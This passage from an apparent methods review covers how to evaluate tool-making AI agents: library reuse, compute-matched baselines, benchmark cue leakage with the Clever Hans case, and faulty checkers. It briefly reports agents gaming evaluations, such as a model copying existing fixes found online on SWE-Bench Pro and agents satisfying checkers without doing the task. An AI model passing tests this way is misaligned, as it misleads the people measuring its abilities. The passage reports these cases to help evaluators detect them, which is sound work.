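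TroVE's logs were not public, so the researchers ran the system again on MATH and got accuracies within two percentage points of the original ones. The final libraries contained 15 functions, not counting stored lines that load standard Python packages, which the model could have written from memory. All 15 were in three of the seven branches of mathematics. Only two of them contributed to a correct answer on a later question. A test for perfect squares did so once and a test for prime numbers did so twice. Even if all three answers depended on the stored functions, they would account for about 0.1 of the 8 percentage points that TroVE seemed to gain.

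Given these counts, direct reuse is very unlikely to be the main cause of the gains. Stored lemmas may still have helped as examples, or LEGO-Prover's evolver may have reused lemmas while improving others.

### Removing reuse and keeping everything else

To test for any kind of reuse, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own library. The system could still request, prove and retry lemmas, but it could not carry anything from one problem to another. On 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, this version solved one fewer than the full system. The experiment is too small to show much, because the benefit in the original ablation was 3.3 percentage points, less than half a problem in 12, and 12 problems also give the full system little to share.

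Their ablation of TroVE is more convincing. They replaced the five attempts that import functions with more attempts of the other two kinds, so the model still wrote 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four branches they tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two of them. In number theory, for example, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library had contained only lines that load packages.

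They call the original ablations "not unreasonable" but too aggressive in hindsight. If an ablation removes a library along with the retries or extra attempts that came with it, a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the stored tools helped. The private libraries and the replacement attempts are better controls for an evaluator to copy because each changes little besides reuse.

### Lemmas used once

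In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) returned to LEGO-Prover with three models and a way to measure soft reuse. Their measure is based on an edit distance, which is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. They split a lemma at the spaces and count how many of its pieces would have to be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear inside the finished proof. Insertions are free, because a lemma is normally only a small part of a proof. If a lemma has *N* pieces and *d* of them need changing, its similarity to the proof is

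1 − *d*/*N*.

The same measure works for code. Suppose a stored decoder contains the line `t = raw / 100 + offset`, and a new script consists of the line `temp = raw / 10 + offset`. Two of the seven pieces differ, so the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or about 71%.

Similarity can also be high by chance, since proofs share many standard phrases. The researchers therefore compared the lemmas that the prover had received with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved for the prover, and with unrelated lemmas by human mathematicians.

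The prover did use its library. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a retrieved lemma's name. Close matches were also more common among retrieved lemmas than among those the prover had not received. But when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled parts of at least two solutions, the difference disappeared. With all three models, no lemma appeared word for word in the solutions to more than one problem.

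The researchers conclude that the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. This is plausible because the prover asks for lemmas that would help with the current problem and the evolver tries to supply them, so the library can fill with lemmas that are useful for only one proof. Retrieval also limited reuse. For some problems, the system retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another problem, so the prover had no opportunity to reuse one.

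### Comparing agents on the same budget

If the lemmas were not reused, something else must explain LEGO-Prover's higher scores. The 2025 study compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that prompts a model to turn the informal proof directly into a formal one and repairs some errors automatically. The original comparison gave both methods the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt involves more steps, and the evolver uses computing time in parallel. Using price as a stand-in for computing, the researchers estimated that a LEGO-Prover attempt cost 5.8 times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o-mini, 5.9 times with GPT-4o and 14.2 times with o3-mini.

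*Matched compute* means giving both systems the same computing budget before comparing them. The table shows the share of problems solved under each rule.

| Model | Test problems | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 244 | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | about 49 | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | about 24 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

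LEGO-Prover did better than the simpler method with the two stronger models when both methods had the same number of attempts. On an equal budget, LEGO-Prover got only 9 attempts per problem with GPT-4o, compared with 50 for the simpler method, and its lead shrank to less than one percentage point. With o3-mini it got only four attempts per problem and fell behind by about one problem in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

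Limiting LEGO-Prover to fewer attempts might be unfair, because its library may need time to grow. The researchers therefore also ran the simpler method for longer, up to roughly LEGO-Prover's full budget. The simpler method matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout, although the researchers could not afford to extend the o3-mini runs that far.

The budget matters because repeated attempts alone can raise a success rate substantially. If a simple method succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, a method that uses six times as much of the budget per attempt must succeed about 47% of the time to match the chance of at least one success in six simple attempts.

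### TroVE with an equal number of attempts

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to TroVE in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*. When they let the baseline write 15 programs per question, as TroVE does, its accuracy was 24%, twice the 12% reported in the original paper. With one program per question it scored 14%, so they suspect the original baseline was also limited to one.

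They also found a coding mistake that had lowered TroVE's accuracy. The TroVE paper describes one vote among all 15 answers, but the published code first chose a winner within each group of five and then voted among the three winners. If the right answer appears twice in each group and a different wrong answer appears three times in each, the right answer has the most votes overall, with six out of 15, but loses in every group. Correcting the code raised TroVE's accuracy from 22% in their reproduction to 25%, which was one percentage point above the baseline and not significantly different from it.

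TroVE's three kinds of prompt produced slightly more varied answers, about 5.5 different ones per question compared with 4.8 for the baseline. But if a correct answer had been selected whenever one was present, TroVE would have scored 44% and the baseline 43%. Both methods could therefore have gained far more from better selection than from a library. Comparing the methods by number of model calls also favored TroVE somewhat, because its runs took 148 hours in total and the baseline's took 84.

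The main results come from one small model and one benchmark. The researchers saw a similar pattern on three sets of questions about tables, but they ran each of those tests only once.

### In defence of the libraries

The best defence of the libraries is that these benchmarks may have offered little to reuse. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied for much reuse, and that standard Python packages already contain most of what the questions have in common. An agent can sensibly rewrite a one-line test for prime numbers each time it needs one, so a lack of reuse on such questions is weak evidence about whether the agent would reuse a complicated decoder.

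The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might write more general tools and recognize more occasions to use them. It might equally need them less, since it can solve more problems from scratch. We therefore can't predict from the old results whether stronger models would reuse tools more or less.

A created function can still be useful if it is never reused. LEGO-Prover's creators had said that many lemmas were useful mainly as reference examples, and the 2025 study found that the prover did adapt some of them within single problems. A well-named function can also make a program easier to check, even if no other program calls it. Wang and colleagues argued for TroVE partly on the grounds of readability, and in their study people checked its solutions 31% faster and 13% more accurately than those of the baselines.

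Sesterhenn and colleagues remain optimistic about libraries for agents that carry out long tasks. They cite later work, some of it by TroVE's creators, in which stored tools condensed past experience and made agents more efficient. The 2025 LEGO-Prover study is more sceptical. It suggests that extra computing could also explain the success of DynaSaur, an agent that achieved leading results on a test for general assistants although its creators reported little direct reuse.

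### Training one model to make and use tools

Most tool-making systems prompt a model that wasn't trained to make tools. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to both make and use tools, with a method they call SMITH. In a building task, the model sees four questions with their answers and writes a Python function and a description of its inputs. A copy of the model then tries up to 16 new and harder questions, and sees the description but not the code. The model earns credit for a question only if the copy calls the tool successfully and answers correctly. In a using task, the model must pick the relevant tool from three and call it correctly.

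After training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.9% on ten kinds of problem it had not trained on. A 30-billion-parameter model that wrote its own tools using LATM's method scored 74.1%.

Tam and colleagues also gave the tools to other models. A small model with 350 million parameters scored 11.6% on the new kinds of problem without tools, 23.4% with tools from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and 42.9% with tools from the trained one. The same small model used both sets of tools, so the difference between the last two scores must come from the tools. The large model also did slightly better with the trained model's tools than with its own (74.5% versus 71.9%).

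Here the researchers observed tool use directly, since an answer counted only if the model had called the tool. One tool also served many questions of the same kind, so this is real reuse. But reuse was compulsory, because a model that answered correctly without the tool got no credit. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether a model would choose to reuse a tool when free to start again. The tests also supplied a fresh tool for each kind of problem, so the model never had to search a library that had grown over months.

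Tool-Genesis, the benchmark that gives generated tools to a fixed second model, provides less direct evidence. Xia and colleagues report how often the second model succeeds but not how often it calls each tool. When GPT-5.1 could run and revise its tools before handing them over, the second model's success rate rose from 37% to 60%. The second model stayed the same, so the improvement probably came from better tools. The benchmark has about 25 tasks for each set of tools, so success across them suggests reuse, but an evaluator would need the call logs to confirm it.

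### Skills that the agent never opens

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the skill folders of coding agents. Skills written by human experts raised the average success rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. For three of these combinations, the researchers also had an agent write skills for each task, then had a fresh agent attempt the same task with those skills.

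| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' own skills may not have caused the losses of about 11 percentage points. On an earlier version of the benchmark, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes, the loss was only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues read a small selection of the logs, mostly from tasks with extreme differences between conditions. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs they checked, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills, so the skills could not have misled it. If those runs are typical, the losses must have some other cause, such as a difference in how the researchers set up or ran the two conditions.

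One can also see in the logs why some skills helped or harmed the agents that opened them. One skill specified millimetres as the unit for measurements in a 3D scan, and both agents that used it reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. In the clearest success, the first agent had worked in the same environment that the grader would later inspect. Its skill listed the exact items the grader would check, so it served as an answer key for that task and would have been little use for another.

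Li and colleagues therefore observed directly whether some agents opened their skills, but they did not test reuse across tasks, because the agents used each skill only on the task for which they had written it. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, has the same limitation. Its agents had 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the original task, and the skills usually did not improve their results. *FinSkillBench* suggests that skills might still help if an agent could test and correct them over many tasks.

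### Counting reuse and opportunities for it

An evaluator should first use the logs to count how often the agent calls, copies or adapts a tool it made for an earlier task. The count should separate successful tasks from failed ones, because agents also call stored tools in tasks they fail, as Haiku often did in EvolveTool-Bench.

The number of times an agent reuses a tool is hard to interpret without the number of opportunities it had. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest building test problems from a known set of shared tools, so the evaluator knows where reuse is possible. For the logger, an evaluator could prepare 40 folders, 30 of which use one of three private formats. The first folder in each format requires a new decoder, which leaves 27 opportunities for reuse. An agent that reuses a decoder for 18 of them has a reuse rate of 67%. If it rewrites the decoder for the other nine, the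 evaluator should be able to tell from the logs whether it searched the library and missed the tool, found it and rejected it, or never looked.

Animal researchers can often track the tool itself. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let bonobos and orangutans choose from suitable and unsuitable tools for an apparatus that held food. The apes then had to leave the room, and could get the food later only if they had taken a suitable tool with them and brought it back. Some did so after as long as 14 hours. Including unsuitable tools helped show whether the apes preferred useful objects or would carry anything. An ape without its tool could not get the food, whereas an agent can often write its script again in seconds. Not reusing a tool may therefore be a reasonable choice for an agent, so the evaluator has to measure what reuse would have saved.

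### Deleting and exchanging libraries

To find out whether reuse helps, the evaluator can let an agent build its tool library on one set of tasks, then give copies of the agent different libraries and test them on a second set.

| Library during the second set | What a comparison with the agent's own library measures |
|---|---|
| None | How much the agent depends on its stored tools |
| One that empties after every task | What it gains by carrying tools from one task to another |
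| Another agent's, built on the same tasks | Whether its own tools are better or worse than the other agent's |
| Irrelevant tools of similar number and length | Whether the content of the tools matters |

Wang, Xie and colleagues made the first comparison with Voyager, which completed new tasks more slowly without its library. Exchanging libraries can help explain why two agents have different success rates. If agent B catches up with the more successful agent A after receiving A's library, A's advantage lies in its tools. If B stays behind, A may be better at finding or applying tools. In a test of this kind, SMITH's tools helped models that had not written them.

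Experiments need irrelevant tools as a control because a library also adds text to the model's input, which can help or distract it. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents received skills that a keyword search had picked for the task, and others received three irrelevant skills of matching length. The skills found by search never outperformed the irrelevant ones. A skill chosen to fit the task made a decisive difference only when it contained knowledge the model lacked.

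A large library can also hurt performance. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 economic data tasks. Agents solved 28.1% of them with no skills, 11.4% when the harness loaded the whole library, and 28.3% with five retrieved skills. Compared with agents that had no skills, those with five retrieved skills solved more of the 150 tasks that came from the same families as the skills (72 versus 66) but fewer of the other 210 (30 versus 35). Both differences are small enough to be chance, but an evaluator should still report tasks with and without a matching tool separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in the total.

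### Paying for the library

All of these comparisons should give each agent the same total compute, including what it uses to make, test and search for tools as well as to solve the tasks. The evaluator should also check that the simpler agent works properly. When Tam and colleagues ran TroVE as a baseline, they found faults in how it processed and graded the new model's code. Fixing them raised the score from 40.6% to 55.9%.

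An evaluator can then work out how often an agent has to reuse a tool before the library pays for itself. Suppose an agent can write a logger decoder for 30 cents (all prices here are invented). Testing and describing it for the library costs another 20 cents, running the stored copy costs 2 cents, and searching the library adds 1 cent to every task. Each reuse saves 28 cents. Over 100 tasks, the library costs an extra 20 + 100 = 120 cents, so the agent has to reuse the decoder at least five times to save money. A user might still prefer the library with fewer reuses if a person has checked the stored decoder, because a newly written one could contain a new mistake.

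## Cues and obstacles in the test itself

All of these controls compare an agent's results under different conditions, so they work only if the test measures those results properly. An agent can pass without the ability being tested if something in the test gives the answer away, or fail if an obstacle in the test prevents it from using that ability. Psychologists learned to look for giveaways from the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

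### The horse and the questioner

The horse Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and several experts had accepted that he could add, read and name musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing this, first with questions whose answers nobody present knew. When Pfungst held up a number that no person could see, Hans tapped it correctly in 8% of 49 tests, and in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. For addition, Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the answer.

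Hans therefore needed something from the questioner. Pfungst tested whether it was a visual cue by fitting Hans with large blinders and having the questioner stand where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so the discomfort of wearing them cannot explain his failures.

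An earlier pair of blinders had been too small, and Hans strained to look around them. With these blinders, he was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 tests in which nobody could tell whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as ones in which Hans could not. By that count, Hans was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, and some observers concluded that he did not need to. A control that blocks a cue only some of the time can be worse than no control, because people believe they have ruled the cue out.

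Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up slightly when Hans reached the right number. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. If he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. The blinders had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner, and this test showed that the movements alone were enough to control his answers.

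Hans tapped until a movement stopped him, so he never chose a number. Similarly, an agent doesn't have to choose a decoder if the harness lets it submit one after another and ends the run as soon as one is correct. The evaluator can avoid this by requiring a final answer before revealing whether any decoder is correct.

### Blind testing

In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complains that researchers still forget this lesson. His rule is that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. He doesn't accept assurances that an experimenter looked straight ahead and gave no feedback, because Hans's questioners did not know they were giving any. One early solution was the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which hides the experimenter from the animal while the experimenter sets out the food and while the animal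 responds.

Other studies hide only part of the experimenter. In *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping*, the experimenter covered all the tools with both hands while setting up, so that none would attract special attention, then sat silent and still in mirrored sunglasses. Sunglasses hide the eyes but not movements of the head, which Hans responded to.

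Keeping the answer from the experimenter is safer. In *Vocal usage learning and vocal comprehension learning in harbor seals*, the experimenter listened to white noise through headphones while a computer played a sound to the seal. In *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs*, owners shut their eyes, blocked their ears and sang loudly while someone else had the dog perform the action it would later have to repeat.

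Scoring should also be done blind. Beran describes an experiment in which handlers of detection dogs wrongly believed that certain places contained a target scent, and reported more alerts there. He takes this as evidence that the handlers influenced their dogs, but the handlers reported the alerts themselves, so their beliefs may also have affected what they counted as an alert. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* adds that keeping the handler ignorant is not enough if an observer in the room knows the answer. Someone who judges whether an agent's decoder is general or only fits one folder should not know which agent wrote it or under which condition.

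### Where an agent can find the answer

Most tests of agents run without a person present, but the harness can still give the answer away.

| Source of the cue | Example in the logger task | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Write a decoder for the 12-byte records" | Say only that the user wants a chart |
| Names and descriptions | A helper function called `time_then_temperature` | Use neutral names |
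| Example solutions | A decoder for a sister product in the project's history | Search everything the agent can read |
| Feedback | An error message that prints the expected temperature | Withhold expected values |

One way to detect such cues is to give the test to a program that cannot have the ability. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, did this for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks of the time. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from features such as single words, pairs of neighbouring words and readability scores. To correct for lucky guesses, they used Cohen's kappa,

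κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of correct predictions and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A classifier that gets 75% of balanced yes-or-no questions right has a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa was fairly high on several benchmarks, although the classifiers could not reason about law or logic, and near zero or negative on others.

This shows that cues existed, but not that language models used them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores on questions the classifiers got right with their scores on questions the classifiers got wrong. Where the classifiers did well, the models often scored higher on the questions the classifiers got right, but the team calls the evidence inconclusive because of the exceptions. Questions with typical wording may also be easier, which could produce the same difference even if the models didn't use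 the cues.

*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, reports a much larger leak. An audit found that early task descriptions contained 58 of the 61 constants that the hidden checks tested for. A program that only copied values from the description solved the pilot tasks. The researchers discarded those results, removed the constants and made the copying program a permanent part of their quality checks.

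Agents can also look for answers outside the task description. Hyrax, which sells code review, summarizes an audit by the coding company Cursor in *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had found an existing fix online or in the project's history in 63% of its successes on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell by 14 percentage points. If the model had needed every fix it looked up, its score would have fallen by 63%, so a 14-point fall would mean it had originally solved only about 22% of the tasks. But Hyrax describes it as one of the highest-scoring models, so it could probably pass many of these tasks without looking anything up, though perhaps from memory. A log that shows an agent copying a solution is therefore only weak evidence that the agent could not have produced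 one.

### Faulty checkers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates two requirements for a sound test. The first is *task validity*, which means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Cues undermine this requirement. The second is *outcome validity*, which means that the checker reports success if and only if the agent succeeded, so a faulty checker undermines it.

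Agents sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the task, and a carelessly written checker can also pass an honest mistake. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A checker that checks only the places along the way would accept a driving route.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official checkers of six agent benchmarks by running solutions of known quality through them. These are the results for four of the benchmarks.

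| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a right one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks after the removal of part of the reference solution |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective output |

These counts can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because Zhang and colleagues looked for different faults in each. The figure of 27 tasks for Agents' Last Exam includes only faults that they confirmed by running a counterexample. It rises to 62 with the addition of faults that a second AI reviewer failed to refute but nobody confirmed this way. Most of the faults in that benchmark made the checker too lenient. One checker for a medical-style survival analysis searched the program's text for certain patterns and passed a solution that had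 replaced the survival times with random numbers.

Strict checkers are also common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Because OpenAI chose hard tasks, the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, but about 16% of all 500 tasks would be faulty even if the other 362 were perfect. One hidden test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

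A test of tool invention can favour agents that recall a solution over agents that construct one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. An agent that had worked out its own solution would probably have failed.

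OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Automated review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely to report tests that checked too little.

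### How checker errors affect a comparison

A faulty checker does not always ruin a comparison between two conditions. Let *t* be the share of runs in which the agent really makes a working tool, *r* the share of working tools that the checker rejects, and *w* the share of faulty tools that it accepts. The reported success rate is

*t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*w*.

If *r* and *w* are the same in both conditions, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − *r* − *w*. For example, with *r* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3, true rates of 80% and 50% become reported rates of 78% and 60%. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, but the same condition still has the higher rate.

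A checker can distort the comparison between two conditions if it makes more errors in one than in the other. Suppose the checker for the logger task accepts fields only in their published order. In the transfer test with a new order, it would reject correct decoders, and the agent's score would fall as if the agent had relied on memory. An evaluator should run at least one correct decoder and several faulty ones through the checker in every version of the task.

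### Right answers from unintended rules

Even with a perfect checker, a correct answer can come from a rule that the test's designers did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), from Mitchell's group, asked models to explain their answers to puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

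In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. A human participant gave that rule, but Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the colours as digits, took the digits that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. Its rule fitted all the examples and produced the right answer, but it would fail if the experimenters assigned different digits to the colours.

The current version of the paper gives more exact figures than Mitchell's keynote. About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or unintended, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about another 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of those were wrong or unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. The true gap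 could still be noticeably smaller than the main figures suggest. People also saw colours, so the digits could not have misled them.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases they examined. The rule is easier to check in tests of tool-making, because the tool contains it. Evaluators can read the script to see how it finds the temperature, then run it on a file for which the intended rule and the accidental one give different results.

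### Abilities that the test hides

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what the subject does in a particular test. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives a classic example. Jean Piaget noticed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know the toy still exists. Later researchers argued that infants may know this but forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements.

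Animal researchers therefore adapt each test to the species. Rane and colleagues describe this as meeting the organism where it is, and add that a test should never put the animal at a disadvantage. The change from pushing to pulling in the trap tube followed this principle.

The format of a test can greatly affect the results. When Beger and colleagues presented ConceptARC puzzles as images, accuracy fell sharply, but the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

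| Model, with images and Python tools | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with abstract reasoning. Letting o3 run Python raised its accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software. When the grids were given as digits, a larger reasoning budget raised o3's accuracy from 68.3% to 77.1%. An evaluator who tested o3 only on images and without tools would have greatly underestimated it.

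The harness can hide an ability in the same way. Zhang and colleagues had several harnesses use one model, GLM-5.2, to write checkers for agent tasks. Writing a checker is a form of tool-making, because the checker is a program that must work on solutions the model has not seen. On one benchmark of customer-service tasks, the checkers' agreement with the official ones ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.73 across seven ordinary harnesses. On tasks with complicated software environments, the ordinary harnesses did badly mainly because they often failed to deliver a checker.

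Some tasks are impossible for any agent. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 of those runs the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected its work, and in the other seven the task was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. Because the team reviewed only failures, these figures don't show how often the benchmarks passed incorrect work.

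An evaluator can find such obstacles by running a known solution in the harness with the agent's permissions and time limit. If the solution fails, the agent's failures on that task are uninformative. If it passes, the task is possible, but the agent may still struggle with the format.

### When help becomes a cue

Removing an obstacle can look like giving a cue, since both raise the score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, extra instructions raised the kappa of checkers written with Claude Code from 0.24 to 0.59 on Terminal-Bench. The instructions listed the evidence that a checker would receive and gave general advice, such as rejecting a solution that does nothing and making sure the file loads. This seems closer to removing an obstacle, because none of it contained the answer to a particular task. On the customer-service tasks, the model could also consult a library of rules for the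 relevant business. Providing the library would be fair when testing whether the model can write a checker, but it would be a cue if the model were supposed to work out the rules for itself.

Whether help is fair therefore depends on the ability being tested. In a test of whether an agent recognizes that it needs a tool, even a remark that a useful tool exists is a cue, and the long-division experiment described earlier showed how strongly such a remark can affect the result. The same remark may be harmless in a test of whether the agent can build a decoder. Help contains too much of the answer if the agent can write a working decoder from it alone, which the blind decoders described earlier can reveal.

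Evaluators must also give the same help in the test and control conditions. An agent might write a decoder in 90% of runs when the prompt reminds it that it may write scripts, and in 10% when the prompt does not, regardless of whether it needs one. If the evaluator gives the reminder only when no decoder is available, the agent will write one in 90% of those runs and 10% of the others, so it will seem highly responsive to need. With the reminder in both conditions, both rates are 90% and the apparent responsiveness disappears. Pfungst followed the same principle when he kept the blinders on Hans while the questioner stepped into view.

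This rule applies to conditions within one agent's test, so different agents can have different harnesses. One model may need its files as text and another may work better with images, just as a crow and an ape need different equipment. The evaluator can choose the best format for each model, then keep it fixed while changing the label, the layout or whether the task requires a tool. Differences between the models' overall scores would still partly reflect how well the evaluator had adapted the test to each model.

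## A combined test for a tool-making agent, worked through

Each control in the earlier sections rules out only one or two explanations of an agent's success, so an evaluator has to combine several to explain why a particular agent builds tools that work. The example evaluation below does this for the logger problem. All its results are invented.

### The task and its conditions

The evaluator collects 40 published binary formats that store device readings and, for each one, creates an invented partner with the same fields in a random order under an arbitrary label. The agent has to report the readings in every record in as few steps as possible, where a step is one command or message. It can print the bytes and convert them by hand, or it can write a decoder.

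Four conditions test when the agent builds a tool. The agent receives either eight records or one in an invented format, is told that no more will follow, and chooses how to decode them. The prompt is either neutral or adds that a script may help, and each version is used with both numbers of records. The single record serves as the control in which the agent doesn't need a tool. It is a better control here than supplying a decoder, which would reveal the layout.

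In six more conditions, the agent has to write a decoder, so every run produces one to score. Four of them form the two-by-two transfer design: the published format, the published layout with a new label, the invented layout with the published label, and the invented format. In these four, the agent can inspect the file but can't run its decoder. The fifth also uses the invented format but lets the agent run and revise its decoder. In the sixth, the evaluator withholds the file, so the agent has only the other materials to work from. The evaluator specifies the form of the output and scores every decoder on held-out records.

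The last three conditions use a second series of eight records in each invented format, and the agent again chooses how to decode them. It starts one condition with the 40 decoders it wrote when it could run code, one with an empty library, and one with another agent's decoders.

With one run per format, the thirteen conditions take 520 runs. Combining every option for need, prompt, label, layout, feedback and library would create 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 conditions and take 3,840 runs. The smaller design is more practical but can miss interactions, such as a prompt that helps only when the label is familiar.

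### When a decoder pays for itself

Suppose that in a pilot study where the agent may not write code, it decodes records accurately by hand in 6 steps each. Writing a decoder takes 12 steps, and running it takes 1 step per record. For *n* records, the agent needs 6*n* steps by hand and 12 + *n* with a decoder. The decoder saves 5 steps per record, so writing and using it takes fewer steps in total when 5*n* > 12, which means for three or more records.

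| Records | Steps by hand | Steps with a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 8 | 48 | 20 |

A decoder saves steps only on the records that remain, so an agent that has decoded five of eight records by hand can still save steps by writing one, but after six it can't.

An agent that doesn't know how many records to expect faces a harder decision. If each record is followed by another with probability *q*, the expected number still to decode, including the current one, is 1/(1 − *q*). This exceeds 2.4 only when *q* is above about 58%. An evaluator who doesn't specify the number of records therefore can't call either choice a mistake.

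The threshold also depends on the agent's skill. If only 60% of its decoders work and it discards the failures immediately, the expected saving falls to 3 steps per record, and building one saves steps overall only from the fifth record. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their vault game by comparing the expected lengths of the two routes. An evaluator needs to repeat the pilot for every model, because a choice that wastes steps for one may save them for another.

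### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the five rival explanations to this design. A dash means that the explanation makes no prediction.

| Change, and what to look for | Retrieval | Trial and error | Cueing | Fixed habit | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record instead of eight: does the agent build less often? | – | – | – | No | – |
| Suggestive prompt: does it build more often? | – | – | – | No | – |
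| New label on the published layout: do fewer decoders work? | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Published label on the invented layout, compared with an arbitrary label: do fewer work? | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Invented format instead of the published one: do fewer work? | Yes | No | No | – | Perhaps |
| Running code allowed: do more work? | No | Many more | No | – | A few more |
| File withheld: do decoders for the invented format still work? | No | No | Yes | – | No |
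| Library deleted or exchanged: does the number of steps change? | – | – | – | No | – |

A fixed habit is compatible with each of the other four explanations, so no single condition can distinguish it from any of them. The evaluator needs at least one result about building and one about the decoders.

Without the condition that withholds the file, the evaluator would also find it nearly impossible to tell cueing from construction. That condition does not detect cues in error messages, so the evaluator has to check for those separately.

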